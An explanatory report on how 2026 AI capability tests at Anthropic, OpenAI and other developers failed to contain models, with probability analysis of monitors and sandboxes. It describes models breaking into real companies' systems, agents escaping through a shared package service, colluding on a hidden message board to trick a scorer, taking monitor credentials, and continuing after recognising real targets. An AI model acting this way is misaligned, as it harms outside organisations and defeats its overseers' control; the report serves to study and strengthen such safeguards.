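# Assumptions of Automatic Containment and Error Detection in AI and Safety-Critical Testing

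## What testers assume about containment and error detection

People test hazardous technology to find out how it fails, and they try to set up the test so that a failure hurts nobody. Engineers run jet engines in reinforced cells, and AI developers run new models on computers they have tried to cut off from the internet. The usual protections are a physical or digital boundary and a way to notice trouble, such as an alarm, a test suite, a backup system, or a human reviewer.

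Testers often take containment and error detection for granted. The containment assumption is that anything that goes wrong will stay inside the test environment. The detection assumption is that existing monitors, test suites, backups or reviewers will catch errors without anyone looking for them. Either may be true of a given test. But in the summer of 2026, the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, each disclosed that AI systems under test had acted against real people or organisations outside the test environment. Radiotherapy and military aviation have older examples of the same misplaced confidence.

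Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* contains two analogies that show what is at stake when testers assume containment. Testers picture something like a closed arena where a carmaker's staff drive overpowered trucks whose engines work only inside the walls. The drivers may hurt themselves, but nobody outside is at risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested a different analogy, in which an aeroplane on a test flight crashes into people on the ground.

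### The parts of an AI test

Most of these tests take place in a sandbox, a computing environment that should keep the effects of a test, including its failures, inside an intended boundary. This property is called containment. Few sandboxes are completely sealed. Those in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) are isolated virtual computers that carry out the actions a model chooses, such as editing a file. For some tasks, OpenAI disabled internet access but still let the models install software through a service it hosted internally. A model without tools cannot show much of what it can do, so a useful sandbox has openings, and containment depends on how well they are controlled.

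An evaluation run is one attempt by an AI system at one test task, and its transcript records what the system wrote and did. Developers accumulate far more transcripts than people can read closely. For example, the review described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covered 141,006 runs.

Many of those runs were capture-the-flag tests, security exercises in which the model must find a hidden piece of data on a practice network. Anthropic gives the model a fictional scenario but prescribes no method, because the testers want to see which routes it finds. This makes the task an open-ended instruction to break into systems. Unless the testers specify which systems are off limits, only the network restricts which ones the model can break into.

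A monitor is a person or program that watches a system and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. Its detection rate is the share of real failures it catches, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Raising the detection rate usually raises the false alarm rate too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that reviews a model's whole course of action, because steps that look acceptable one at a time can add up to something no one would approve. The monitor can pause the session, and the user can resume it if the alarm was false. OpenAI made the first version deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt less "without weakening the safeguards". It did not publish the monitor's detection rate or false alarm rate, so readers cannot check whether it reduced interruptions without missing more failures.

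Testers also rely on redundancy, the use of more than one safeguard for the same purpose, so that one can fail without harm.

### How each assumption excuses the other

For an escape to go unnoticed, the boundary has to give way and the monitor has to miss it. The probability of that is

P(unnoticed escape) = P(escape) × P(miss | escape).

A tester who is sure that a system is very unlikely to escape its sandbox has little reason to spend money on monitoring, and may accept a weak monitor. A tester who trusts the monitor may likewise accept a leaky sandbox. Each judgement is sensible if the other protection works, but an organisation that makes both judgements may not have checked either protection.

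The second factor, the chance that the monitor will miss an escape, is also easy to misjudge. It may be much higher than the monitor's ordinary miss rate, because someone who designs a monitor for a closed network has little reason to make it look for traffic leaving that network.

Both patterns appeared in 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that the test that led to a breach at Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets, took place in "a highly isolated environment". OpenAI did not run its monitors of model reasoning there, although it already used them on much of its other work. It has not said that it left them off because it trusted the sandbox. AISI had deliberately given its test systems internet access and, according to its *Incident Report* (2026), relied on general security monitoring, which detected the problem afterward.

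AISI and Anthropic have since strengthened both containment and error detection. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most testing could resume after the institute had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and redesigned its evaluations. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that Anthropic built a check that blocks an apparent escape attempt before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

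### Why developers switch off the filters

Models sold to the public come with misuse filters, often called classifiers, which are separate programs that recognise and block dangerous requests or actions. A capability test has to measure what the model can do without these filters, because developers use the result to decide which safeguards the model needs. If a filter blocks an attempted attack, the tester records a failure without knowing whether the model could have succeeded. OpenAI therefore estimates "maximal cyber capabilities" with its production filters off. Developers allow AISI to disable their filters, and AISI also gave the models internet access to match the conditions of a capable human attacker.

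Testers differ in how many safeguards they remove. The models in Anthropic's incidents ran without external filters or misuse monitoring but still had their safety training. Transformer noted that evaluators often go further and use "helpful-only" versions that lack the guardrails of the public release.

The safeguards that testers remove can have a large effect. When OpenAI later measured how readily a model attacked computing infrastructure during the same kind of test, it found that the tendency could drop more than 100-fold under the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. Without those layers, the test environment has to provide the missing protection, and for unreleased models whose abilities the developer is still trying to establish. Anthropic wrote that running without the usual safeguards "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained."

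Testers have a reason to remove filters that block actions, because blocking an action changes the score, but that reason does not apply to every monitor. A program can read the transcript as it grows and call a human if the model leaves the practice network, without affecting the score on any run that stays inside. OpenAI now requires monitoring of model reasoning in all tool-using evaluations of its more capable models, so it evidently thinks monitoring is compatible with evaluation.

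### Five reasons the assumptions persist

Testers have real grounds for trusting their boundaries and alarms, partly because earlier AI systems did stop at the boundary. OpenAI wrote that when its previous models ran into the limits of a sandbox, they "would simply stop and return to the user." Its newer long-running model often kept trying. In one internal evaluation, OpenAI told it to post its results only to the company's Slack workspace, while the public instructions for the task asked for a submission on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then published its results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that step, so their good record was evidence of how they behaved but little evidence of how strong the sandbox was.

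Conduct also doesn't carry over reliably from one model to the next. InfoCity's *Anthropic разработал тест Siren, проверяющий склонность ИИ-агентов к побегу и нарушению правил* (2026), a Russian-language news report, describes an Anthropic test called Siren. Researchers place a model in one of 26 deliberately flawed sandboxes, with a bait file just beyond the boundary, and enclose both in a second environment with no network connection. Claude Mythos 5 broke the rules in 25.8% of cases and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, while the newest models did so in 0.6% to 1.6%. Later models behaved better in this test, the reverse of what OpenAI saw. InfoCity also reported that the models acted more responsibly when they treated the situation as real, which is a problem for anyone counting on a model's restraint during a test.

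Testers also take comfort in a clean history. AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models, and it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced." A clean history is weaker evidence than it looks. If 300 independent runs pass without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, since a rate of 1% would produce such a streak about one time in twenty. That bound holds only if somebody checked all 300 runs and the next run resembles them. A more capable model breaks the second condition. The first is not always met either. Anthropic's incidents began in April 2026, but the company did not find them until July.

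A sandbox that passes testing may also fail later because its environment changes. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox that failed in the Hugging Face case. In its technical report on the breach, OpenAI warned that several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks can open gaps.

When two organisations share a test, each can believe that the other has checked the environment. Anthropic and Irregular, an outside firm that supplied test environments, misunderstood each other about whether the machines had internet access, and neither realised it. *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary in the security trade publication SC Media, attributes this kind of gap to how such work is contracted. The parties list targets, excluded systems, credentials and stop conditions on the assumption that the environment behaves as they both think it does, so both can follow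 the list without anyone testing the connection. The commentary recommends keeping a record of each evaluation, like the log software teams keep of what they deployed and with which settings, so that an evaluator who discovers a fault months later can tell which runs it affected.

People also take a lack of alerts as a sign of safety, although a monitor that is switched off produces no alerts either. Protections can also fail without anyone noticing. GitLab, a company that sells software-development tools, documents an example in its product for running AI agents. The product's sandbox takes effect only under certain technical conditions. If one of them isn't met, the job runs without the sandbox and leaves a warning in the log. "A flow can run fine and still be unprotected," the company wrote. It has since added a setting that makes the job fail instead, though it cannot guarantee isolation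 for projects that supply their own software images. Long stretches of normal results encourage automation complacency, in which people check an automated system less because they have come to expect it to work. Crash investigators raised this issue after Uber's fatal test drive in 2018.

Finally, testers can mistake several layers of protection for certainty. If two safeguards each fail once in 100 runs, and they fail independently, both fail together once in 10,000. But if a shared fault disables both once in 500 runs, they fail together at least 20 times as often. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and counting safeguards does not reveal it. OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its monitoring works better when a model writes out its intentions. Three monitors that all depend on those written intentions could therefore all miss the same cheating when the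 model leaves its intentions out.

OpenAI's technical report therefore calls for many controls that are independent of one another. The company now also attacks its own defences. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, AI agents that OpenAI set against its rebuilt test environment still found ways out of the virtual machines, and the company says it has fixed these flaws.

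### What silence proves

When a monitor raises no alarm, a failure is less likely but still possible. Suppose 200 of 10,000 evaluation runs (2%) involve a real failure. A monitor that detects 60% of failures catches 120 and misses 80. If its false alarm rate is 1%, it also flags 98 of the 9,800 harmless runs, leaving 9,702 unflagged. Of the 9,782 runs it doesn't flag in total, 80, or about 0.8%, contain a failure.

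In general, with prior failure probability p, detection rate r and false alarm rate f,

P(failure | no alarm) = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

The lack of an alarm lowers the probability from 2% to 0.8%, which is useful but far from conclusive. The table keeps p at 2% and f at 1% and varies only the detection rate.

| Detection rate | Probability of a failure, given no alarm |
|---|---|
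| 99% | 0.02% |
| 90% | 0.21% |
| 60% | 0.82% |
| 30% | 1.42% |
| 10% | 1.82% |
| 1% | 2.00% |

In the last row, the monitor flags failures and harmless runs equally often, so the absence of a flag doesn't change the probability of failure. The same is true when a monitor is not running, and OpenAI's reasoning monitors were not running in the Hugging Face case. The probability of failure after a run with no flag also depends on the starting probability. If a new model fails in 20% of runs where its predecessors failed in 2%, a run that the same 60% monitor doesn't flag still has a 9.2% chance of being a failure.

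If nobody has measured r, the answer could be anywhere from zero to roughly the 2% the tester started with. Anyone who guesses an optimistic value for r will get a reassuring answer, but only because of the guess.

To measure r, testers need cases in which they know something went wrong. OpenAI tested its new monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged the misses to be of low severity, but it gave no rate. The model did not always repeat its earlier actions in the replays, and they could cover only kinds of failure that OpenAI had already found. Airport security uses a more systematic method called planted faults, in which testers insert known errors to measure whether the checks catch them.

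Even when a monitor's detection rate hasn't been measured, an unusually low number of alarms suggests a fault. Over 1,000 independent runs, the monitor in the example should raise about 22 alarms, about 12 real and 10 false. If every run were harmless, it should still raise about ten, and the chance of it raising none would be less than one in 20,000. A tester who sees no alarms in 1,000 runs should check that the monitor is switched on.

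## Anthropic, Irregular and a test network left connected to the internet

Irregular builds simulated company networks on which AI developers test how well their unreleased models can hack. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations while taking capture-the-flag tests on these networks. The networks were connected to the internet, though Anthropic believed they were not, so the models did not have to defeat a sandbox first. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* now carries a correction saying that, by Anthropic's account, the models did not "escape" their test environment.

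### How both companies came to think the machines were offline

Neither company has published the messages or contract terms behind the misunderstanding. Anthropic had run cybersecurity tests since February 2025, most of them without an internet connection, so it was used to offline tests. Irregular's practice varied more. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular explains that it runs thousands of simulations before a model's release, often with different settings, and usually has 48 to 72 hours to finish. It also argues that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet, but it writes that the access was unintentional in the tests that went wrong.

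If a client expects tests to be offline and its supplier connects some of them to the internet, the two can easily make different assumptions about an unlabelled test. This is an inference, but it fits one of Irregular's remedies, which is to document each test's setup and assumptions with its customers. Anthropic says neither company knew about the open connection until July.

A quick check might have missed the fault. In the Opus 4.7 test, the model's own machine had direct internet access. In the test of an unreleased research model, the connection ran through the practice targets, so someone who checked only the model's machine could have concluded that it was offline. Anthropic later wrote that testers should have checked every route to the internet before starting.

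Anthropic also put its mistaken belief into the prompt, telling the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. It set no limits on where they could look for the flag. In at least one test, Irregular's instructions gave the internal addresses of the practice target but did not tell the model to stay there. The models therefore had no instruction to keep away from real systems if the network turned out to be connected to the internet, and they could explain any real website they found as part of the simulation.

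### What happened to the three organisations

Irregular had invented a company name for one test without noticing that it matched a real domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on the practice target, then found the real company and attacked it. It took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model also downloaded users' email addresses and chat histories and deleted a user account. In all four runs, the model recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but this did not make it stop. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

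Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. The package stayed online for less than an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security vendors that install new packages to inspect them. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the vendor's live database. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026. When the scanners installed the package, Mythos 5 took them for scripted actors.

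The test environment shut down the research model's practice target after 24 hours. The model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real and concluded that it was a replica. It then scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's systems. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the system out of scope and stopped.

### Who noticed

Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the time of its disclosure, and neither had detected the intrusion. PyPI's automatic security systems did remove the package, the only known case in which a check worked while a run was still going. But they were scanning for malicious software, and nobody traced the package to an AI test at the time. Hakan (2026), in *The recent Anthropic security incident*, a journalist's newsletter, credits an outsider called Boyd with identifying the package,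 apparently in early August, after Anthropic had described the incident in public.

The companies running the tests missed all of these incidents, the earliest of which dated from April. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

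Anthropic began a full review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face. Anthropic found transcripts that same day suggesting internet access, and halted all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had identified all three incidents, from evidence that had been in its files for up to three months.

### What six runs in 141,006 measures

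The review covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic thought a model could have obtained internet access, and it found six affected runs. That is about 0.004%, or one in 23,500. It is a rate of failures found, which depends on the search as well as on the models:

failures found = failures that occurred × share of them in the reviewed set × share of those that the search recognised.

Anthropic had not measured what share of the affected runs the reviewed set contained, or what share of those the search recognised. If the shares had been 50% and 60%, six findings would have meant 20 affected runs in total.

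Even if the search missed nothing, averaging over every run would understate the risk in a long run whose target has stopped working. The affected runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and Irregular says the trouble usually came late, after hundreds of turns. A model that finds its flag early has little reason to look elsewhere. The six runs are also not independent, since four came from the same test and hit the same company.

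Irregular reports fewer than one incident per 10,000 "advanced simulations". It does not say how it searched for incidents or how many simulations it counted, so its figure can't confirm Anthropic's.

### The fourth incident

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system during another test built by Irregular. It gained administrator access, collected more credentials and read one person's personal information.

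The July review had not covered the January run. Anthropic had been in a hurry to disclose and had relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a batch of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across the batch in August while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and found the run when they scanned it. A closer reading of the transcripts collected in July would not have found the run, because it was not among them.

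Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents Anthropic knew about before it began, and no others of similar or greater severity. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* incorrectly presents the scan as what it took to find the four incidents.

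Finding the known incidents again is a useful but small test of the search. A search that detected only 47% of such incidents would still find four out of four about one time in twenty. The known cases may also be easier to find than unknown ones, because Anthropic studied them before designing the search. The first stage could also have excluded a run whose transcript contained no public address.

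The second stage also has a weakness, because the model that reviews transcripts reads the other model's explanations, which can be wrong. When Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. With that reasoning removed from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50%. The September search did identify the Mythos 5 incident, but Anthropic has not published a detection rate for the search.

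After the wider review, the count of affected runs is seven. Nearly all the evidence for that count comes from Anthropic. The company has signed an agreement giving METR eight weeks, with an option to extend, to investigate independently. METR can interview employees and examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* covers a METR report on Anthropic published on 5 November, but that report concerns the company's research and is separate from the investigation of the break-ins.

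### One supplier, four developers

Anthropic told Irregular about the incidents on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that the same thing had happened to its models. OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had also been told they had no internet access, and that one had mistaken a real website for a fictional target with the same name. That model exploited a basic weakness, then found and used credentials for the site.

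Meta confirmed its own case on 5 August. Its model Muse Spark had exploited a vulnerability at another company. A Meta spokesperson quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for giving the model internet access. Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had entered protected systems at three companies during an Irregular test in May (Willison, 2026).

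These competing developers used the same supplier and so shared a common-cause failure that none of them could have found by counting its own safeguards. Irregular learned of the fault from a customer, which had looked for problems only because another customer had disclosed an unrelated breach.

Irregular argued in August, before Google's confirmation, that the problem came from "a single evaluation scenario" and that the later disclosures were not materially separate incidents. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of the first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario and the fourth involved another challenge in the same test environment. A single scenario may explain the clash of company names but not the PyPI package.

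Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, made a similar objection in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident," he said. He also pointed out that Irregular gives three different explanations for the name clash: human oversight, the real domain not being widely known, and the possibility of new domains appearing after a test has been designed. Continuous rechecking, one of the remedies Irregular proposes, would directly address only the last. Irregular's post does not say how many incidents there were, when they happened, when the planned fixes are due or who is responsible for them, so outsiders can check little of it.

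Irregular defended its failure to detect the incidents by saying that hacking tests produce enormous logs full of suspicious activity, most of it legitimate. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec replied that this was "essentially the job they're supposed to be performing." Irregular is right that it is hard to pick out one improper attack among thousands of permitted ones, but its monitors could more easily have looked for connections to outside addresses. On a network meant to be offline, any such connection is a fault, whatever the model is doing with it.

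The Record reported that Irregular did not answer its questions about the post. The company had said earlier that its investigation was continuing and that it could not give more details. Irregular says in the version of the post on its website that affected third parties were notified, although The Record wrote that the post did not address this.

In a statement reported by Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Irregular stressed that no model had carried out a sandbox escape or "a sophisticated cyber action". That is accurate, but it doesn't help the company much, because a sophisticated escape would at least have meant there was a working barrier to overcome. Semafor also reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that Irregular had cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them.

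### Operational failure or alignment failure?

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a model through a test. In an alignment failure, the model itself behaves in ways its developer does not want. Anthropic argued that the models had been misinformed and believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated.

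The same post undercut that argument. Four of the six affected runs involved Opus 4.7, and Anthropic considered their impact the most serious. In all four, the model recognised that it had reached a real system and carried on. A false belief that the internet was simulated cannot excuse these runs, because the model's mistake was about whether it had permission.

Anthropic changed its position in stages. By 31 August it was describing a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models said they believed. It now calls one of the alignment problems biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and the other recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when that could cause harm.

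The September report supports this with replays. Researchers cut a transcript at a chosen point, changed what the model had seen or written, and let the model continue from there many times.

| Model | Change made to the transcript | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | None | Acted against the real system in 69% of replays |
| Opus 4.7 | Added evidence that the company was real | Acted against it in 67% |
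| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice on the system forbidding access | Acted against it in 23%, mostly by reading data |
| Opus 4.7 | Added an operator's note forbidding access | Took no action against it |
| Mythos 5 | Added strong hints that the internet was real | Continued about as often as before |
| Mythos 5 | Added a flat statement that the host was on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by its original route |
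| Research model | None | Stopped in 5.5% of replays |
| Research model | Inserted into its reasoning that the situation was real | Stopped in every replay |

The research model's result weakens one of Anthropic's main reassurances from July. The company had pointed out that its most recent model stopped on its own, and had cautiously said that the pattern was consistent with more advanced models behaving better. But when researchers replayed the point where the model stopped, it usually continued for at least the next ten actions. Anthropic notes that it might still have stopped eventually.

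The problem for Mythos 5 was that it could recognise evidence of a real system but rarely did so during the task. Researchers showed the outputs from its run, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model, and the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly treated only about 1% that way.

Training may have contributed. Anthropic had made two versions of Mythos 5 and had trained one of them on tasks that rewarded it for accepting that it could not succeed. Anthropic released the other version, partly because employees found it more usable, and now says that leaving out those tasks was a mistake.

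Considerable evidence still supports the operational explanation. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the networks had been isolated as intended, and in replays, a clear prohibition from the operator stopped Opus 4.7 completely. In the January incident, Anthropic's own software also failed. Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its practice target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command to quit did not work, and it tried seven more times. When researchers gave the research model a working way to quit, it quit in every replay from the point where its target disappeared.

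Both failures were therefore real, and the July label was wrong to treat one as less serious. Repairing the network would have prevented these incidents however the models behaved. Better behaviour would have limited the damage on an open network, but it is harder to verify. In one of Anthropic's September tests, Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported in November that, in a different test, the same model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 21% of scenarios. The newer Mythos 5.2 did so in only 3.1%, but it also suspected more often that it was being tested, which makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

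### The checks Anthropic missed and the ones it added

In its July post, Anthropic identified several checks that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely:

- validating every route to the internet before a test began;
- monitoring the test logs in real time;
- reviewing transcripts or network logs more thoroughly;
- telling the models which systems were in scope, or that they did have internet access.

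None of these requires new research. The first would have exposed the fault before any model ran.

By 31 August, Anthropic had acknowledged that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Besides adding the real-time monitor that blocks apparent escape attempts, it moved its high-risk internal cybersecurity tests into stronger sandboxes and used its own unreleased models to look for weaknesses in the sandboxes. It also searched recent internal transcripts and found no case in which a model had broken out of its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden external resources. It found various configuration errors that models had used, but none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

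Anthropic then asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to several practices. Tests should have no internet access by default, and the tester should verify this before every evaluation. Before starting, the tester should also let the model try to escape under close human supervision, preferably inside a second sandbox. Prompts should state boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). A monitor given the permitted scope should end any run that goes outside it and alert a person.

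Testers should also confirm that each task can be solved. In three of the four incidents, the model looked elsewhere after it could not reach its practice target or find the flag there. In these cases, a broken target made the test more dangerous as well as lowering its quality.

Anthropic reported in September that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents. Like OpenAI's replays, this result covers only failures that the developer had already found. Anthropic also asks outside testers to verify their sandboxes and commit to its practices, but the August post describes no procedure for Anthropic to confirm that they have done so. If it relies on their word, it could again be wrong about whether a supplier's machines are offline.

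## OpenAI's test agents and the Hugging Face breach

In the tests that Irregular supplied to Anthropic, OpenAI and others, models reached real companies through a connection that nobody had closed. In the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had closed the direct connection, but its models still got out. For about two months beforehand, the models had left signs of what they were doing, and OpenAI staff saw several of them. This case is therefore largely about how people responded to warnings.

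The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must find a software weakness and use it to retrieve a hidden flag. OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model that it had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. Each agent was a copy of one of these models, working on a task with tools. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, found in the records. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

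### A closed network with shared services

OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet access, but models could install software through a package service, hosted by OpenAI, that could download from the internet. Some workloads could also use a service that retrieved web pages under central controls. Agents in different sandboxes used the same package service, and OpenAI wrote that many shared a single login for it by design.

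The sandbox's own network rules therefore covered only part of the boundary. A program that can send requests to a service with internet access can get out if it finds a way to make the service pass on something it should refuse. It can reach any other machine the service can reach in the same way. Checking every route to the internet, as Anthropic later recommended, means examining every service along the way as carefully as the sandbox.

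Suppose that agents can reach k services with outside connections, and that each independently has a probability q of containing a flaw they can exploit. The chance of at least one way out is

P(way out) = 1 − (1 − q)^k.

With q at 5%, one service gives a 5% chance and ten give 40%. A stronger sandbox wall doesn't change either number.

Running more agents also makes an escape more likely. If each of 1,200 agents had only a 0.1% chance of finding a way out, and they searched independently, there would be a 70% chance that at least one succeeded. In an ordinary test, that would compromise one run, but these agents also left notes for each other in the package service, so a discovery in one sandbox could spread to the rest.

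### Four steps from a warning to a stopped test

A warning prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. A person or program has to detect the activity, someone has to interpret it correctly, they have to escalate it to people with the authority to act, and those people have to stop the test in time. The chance that all this happens is

P(stopped in time) = P(detected) × P(understood | detected) × P(escalated | understood) × P(stopped | escalated).

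If every step works 90% of the time, the whole chain works 66% of the time. If staff correctly understand only 30% of the alerts, the chain works 22% of the time, and a perfect monitor would raise that to only 24%. OpenAI has published enough about its response to show where the chain failed.

| Date in 2026 | Detection | Interpretation | Escalation | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Worked | Failed: staff missed the wider implications | Failed: the leaders of the July response did not know | Agents kept finding ways out |
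| 27 June | Worked | Partly worked: staff identified the activity but misjudged its seriousness | Failed: July's leaders still did not know about the message board | Staff advised against it |
| 4–5 July | Worked, after an outage | Partly worked: staff saw a compromised server and missed the agents' cooperation | Worked | Temporary, until 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Failed at OpenAI | None | None | Hugging Face stopped the intrusion |
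| 19–20 July | Worked, on later activity | Worked within a day | Worked | Began five and a half hours after the alert |

### The warnings of May and June

On 8 May, during a training run, OpenAI accidentally gave an agent a task that depended on files it could not reach. The agent tried to fetch them through the package service and failed. Four days later, another agent needed a missing file and left a note in the package service asking other agents for it. More agents found notes like this and began writing their own. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the service.

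Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI has not identified the team or explained what it did next. The company says only that the broader implications "were not yet understood" and that the leaders who handled the July incident did not know the board existed.

The delay was especially harmful because these were training runs. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for completing tasks, which makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward. OpenAI later found that attempts to probe its infrastructure had become more common during one of the training runs behind the research model, and that some of them had earned rewards. The research model had trained while the message board and the forbidden internet access were available. If OpenAI had stopped the runs in May, it would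 have ended that access and might also have kept the model from learning to look for other ways around its restrictions.

On 27 June, a day after agents had gained administrator control of the package service, a security tool reported that something was scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

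OpenAI has not explained this advice. One likely reason is that agents on a hacking test are supposed to scan and attack things, so tracing the alert to such a test gave responders an innocent explanation. But that explanation only covers attacks on the practice target, not those on the company's own package service, which the agents continued to control for another week.

### An outage, a repair and a restart

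Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the package service crashed it. An alert followed on 5 July, and responders found an unauthorised account and other evidence that someone had taken administrator control. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the known weaknesses and built a new copy of the service. OpenAI reported the main flaw to the software's developer, JFrog, on 6 July and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

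This was a reasonable response to a compromised server, and at first it worked. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents were on the internet again, and later that day they set up a new message board.

OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about before restarting the test, but the agents still had strong reason to look for more. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so each was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700.

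The leaders of the July response might have seen this risk if they had known about the message board. Rebuilding the service had wiped the old board only as a side effect. The team that saw the board in May and the responders who investigated the June alert both knew about it. The company therefore already had the information eight days before the July incident began, but nobody had told the people who would decide whether to restart.

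OpenAI published two accounts of the case on 26 August and accepted more blame in the blog post, which says some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report says "could have" instead. Axios covered the missed warnings in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### The breach and how OpenAI learned of it

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one system to administrator-level access across several groups of servers. According to Greenblatt, the agents most often said they joined the attack to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

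OpenAI's monitoring did not catch the intrusion. Hugging Face's security team, helped by its own AI agents, detected and stopped it, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's own alert, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, was for unusual use of accounts connected to the package service. It came from later attacks on OpenAI's internal systems that had played no part in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI wrote on 21 July that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity "internally". This was true of the alert, but the intrusion into Hugging Face had ended six days earlier. If the agents had stopped after breaching Hugging Face, OpenAI's monitors would have given it no reason to investigate, although Hugging Face might still have traced the attack to OpenAI.

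Responders began stopping the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that raises such alerts. A monitor is not fully independent of the system it watches if that system can obtain the monitor's credentials. In a separate run on the same day, another internal model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

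On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after its own incident. Its investigators had also found the same outside account and the address of OpenAI's package service. The two companies then realized they had probably been investigating the same attack.

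### Would the new monitor have caught it?

OpenAI did not run its monitors of model reasoning on these tests, but it claims that its current system would have paged the security team "more than a day" before the agents breached Hugging Face.

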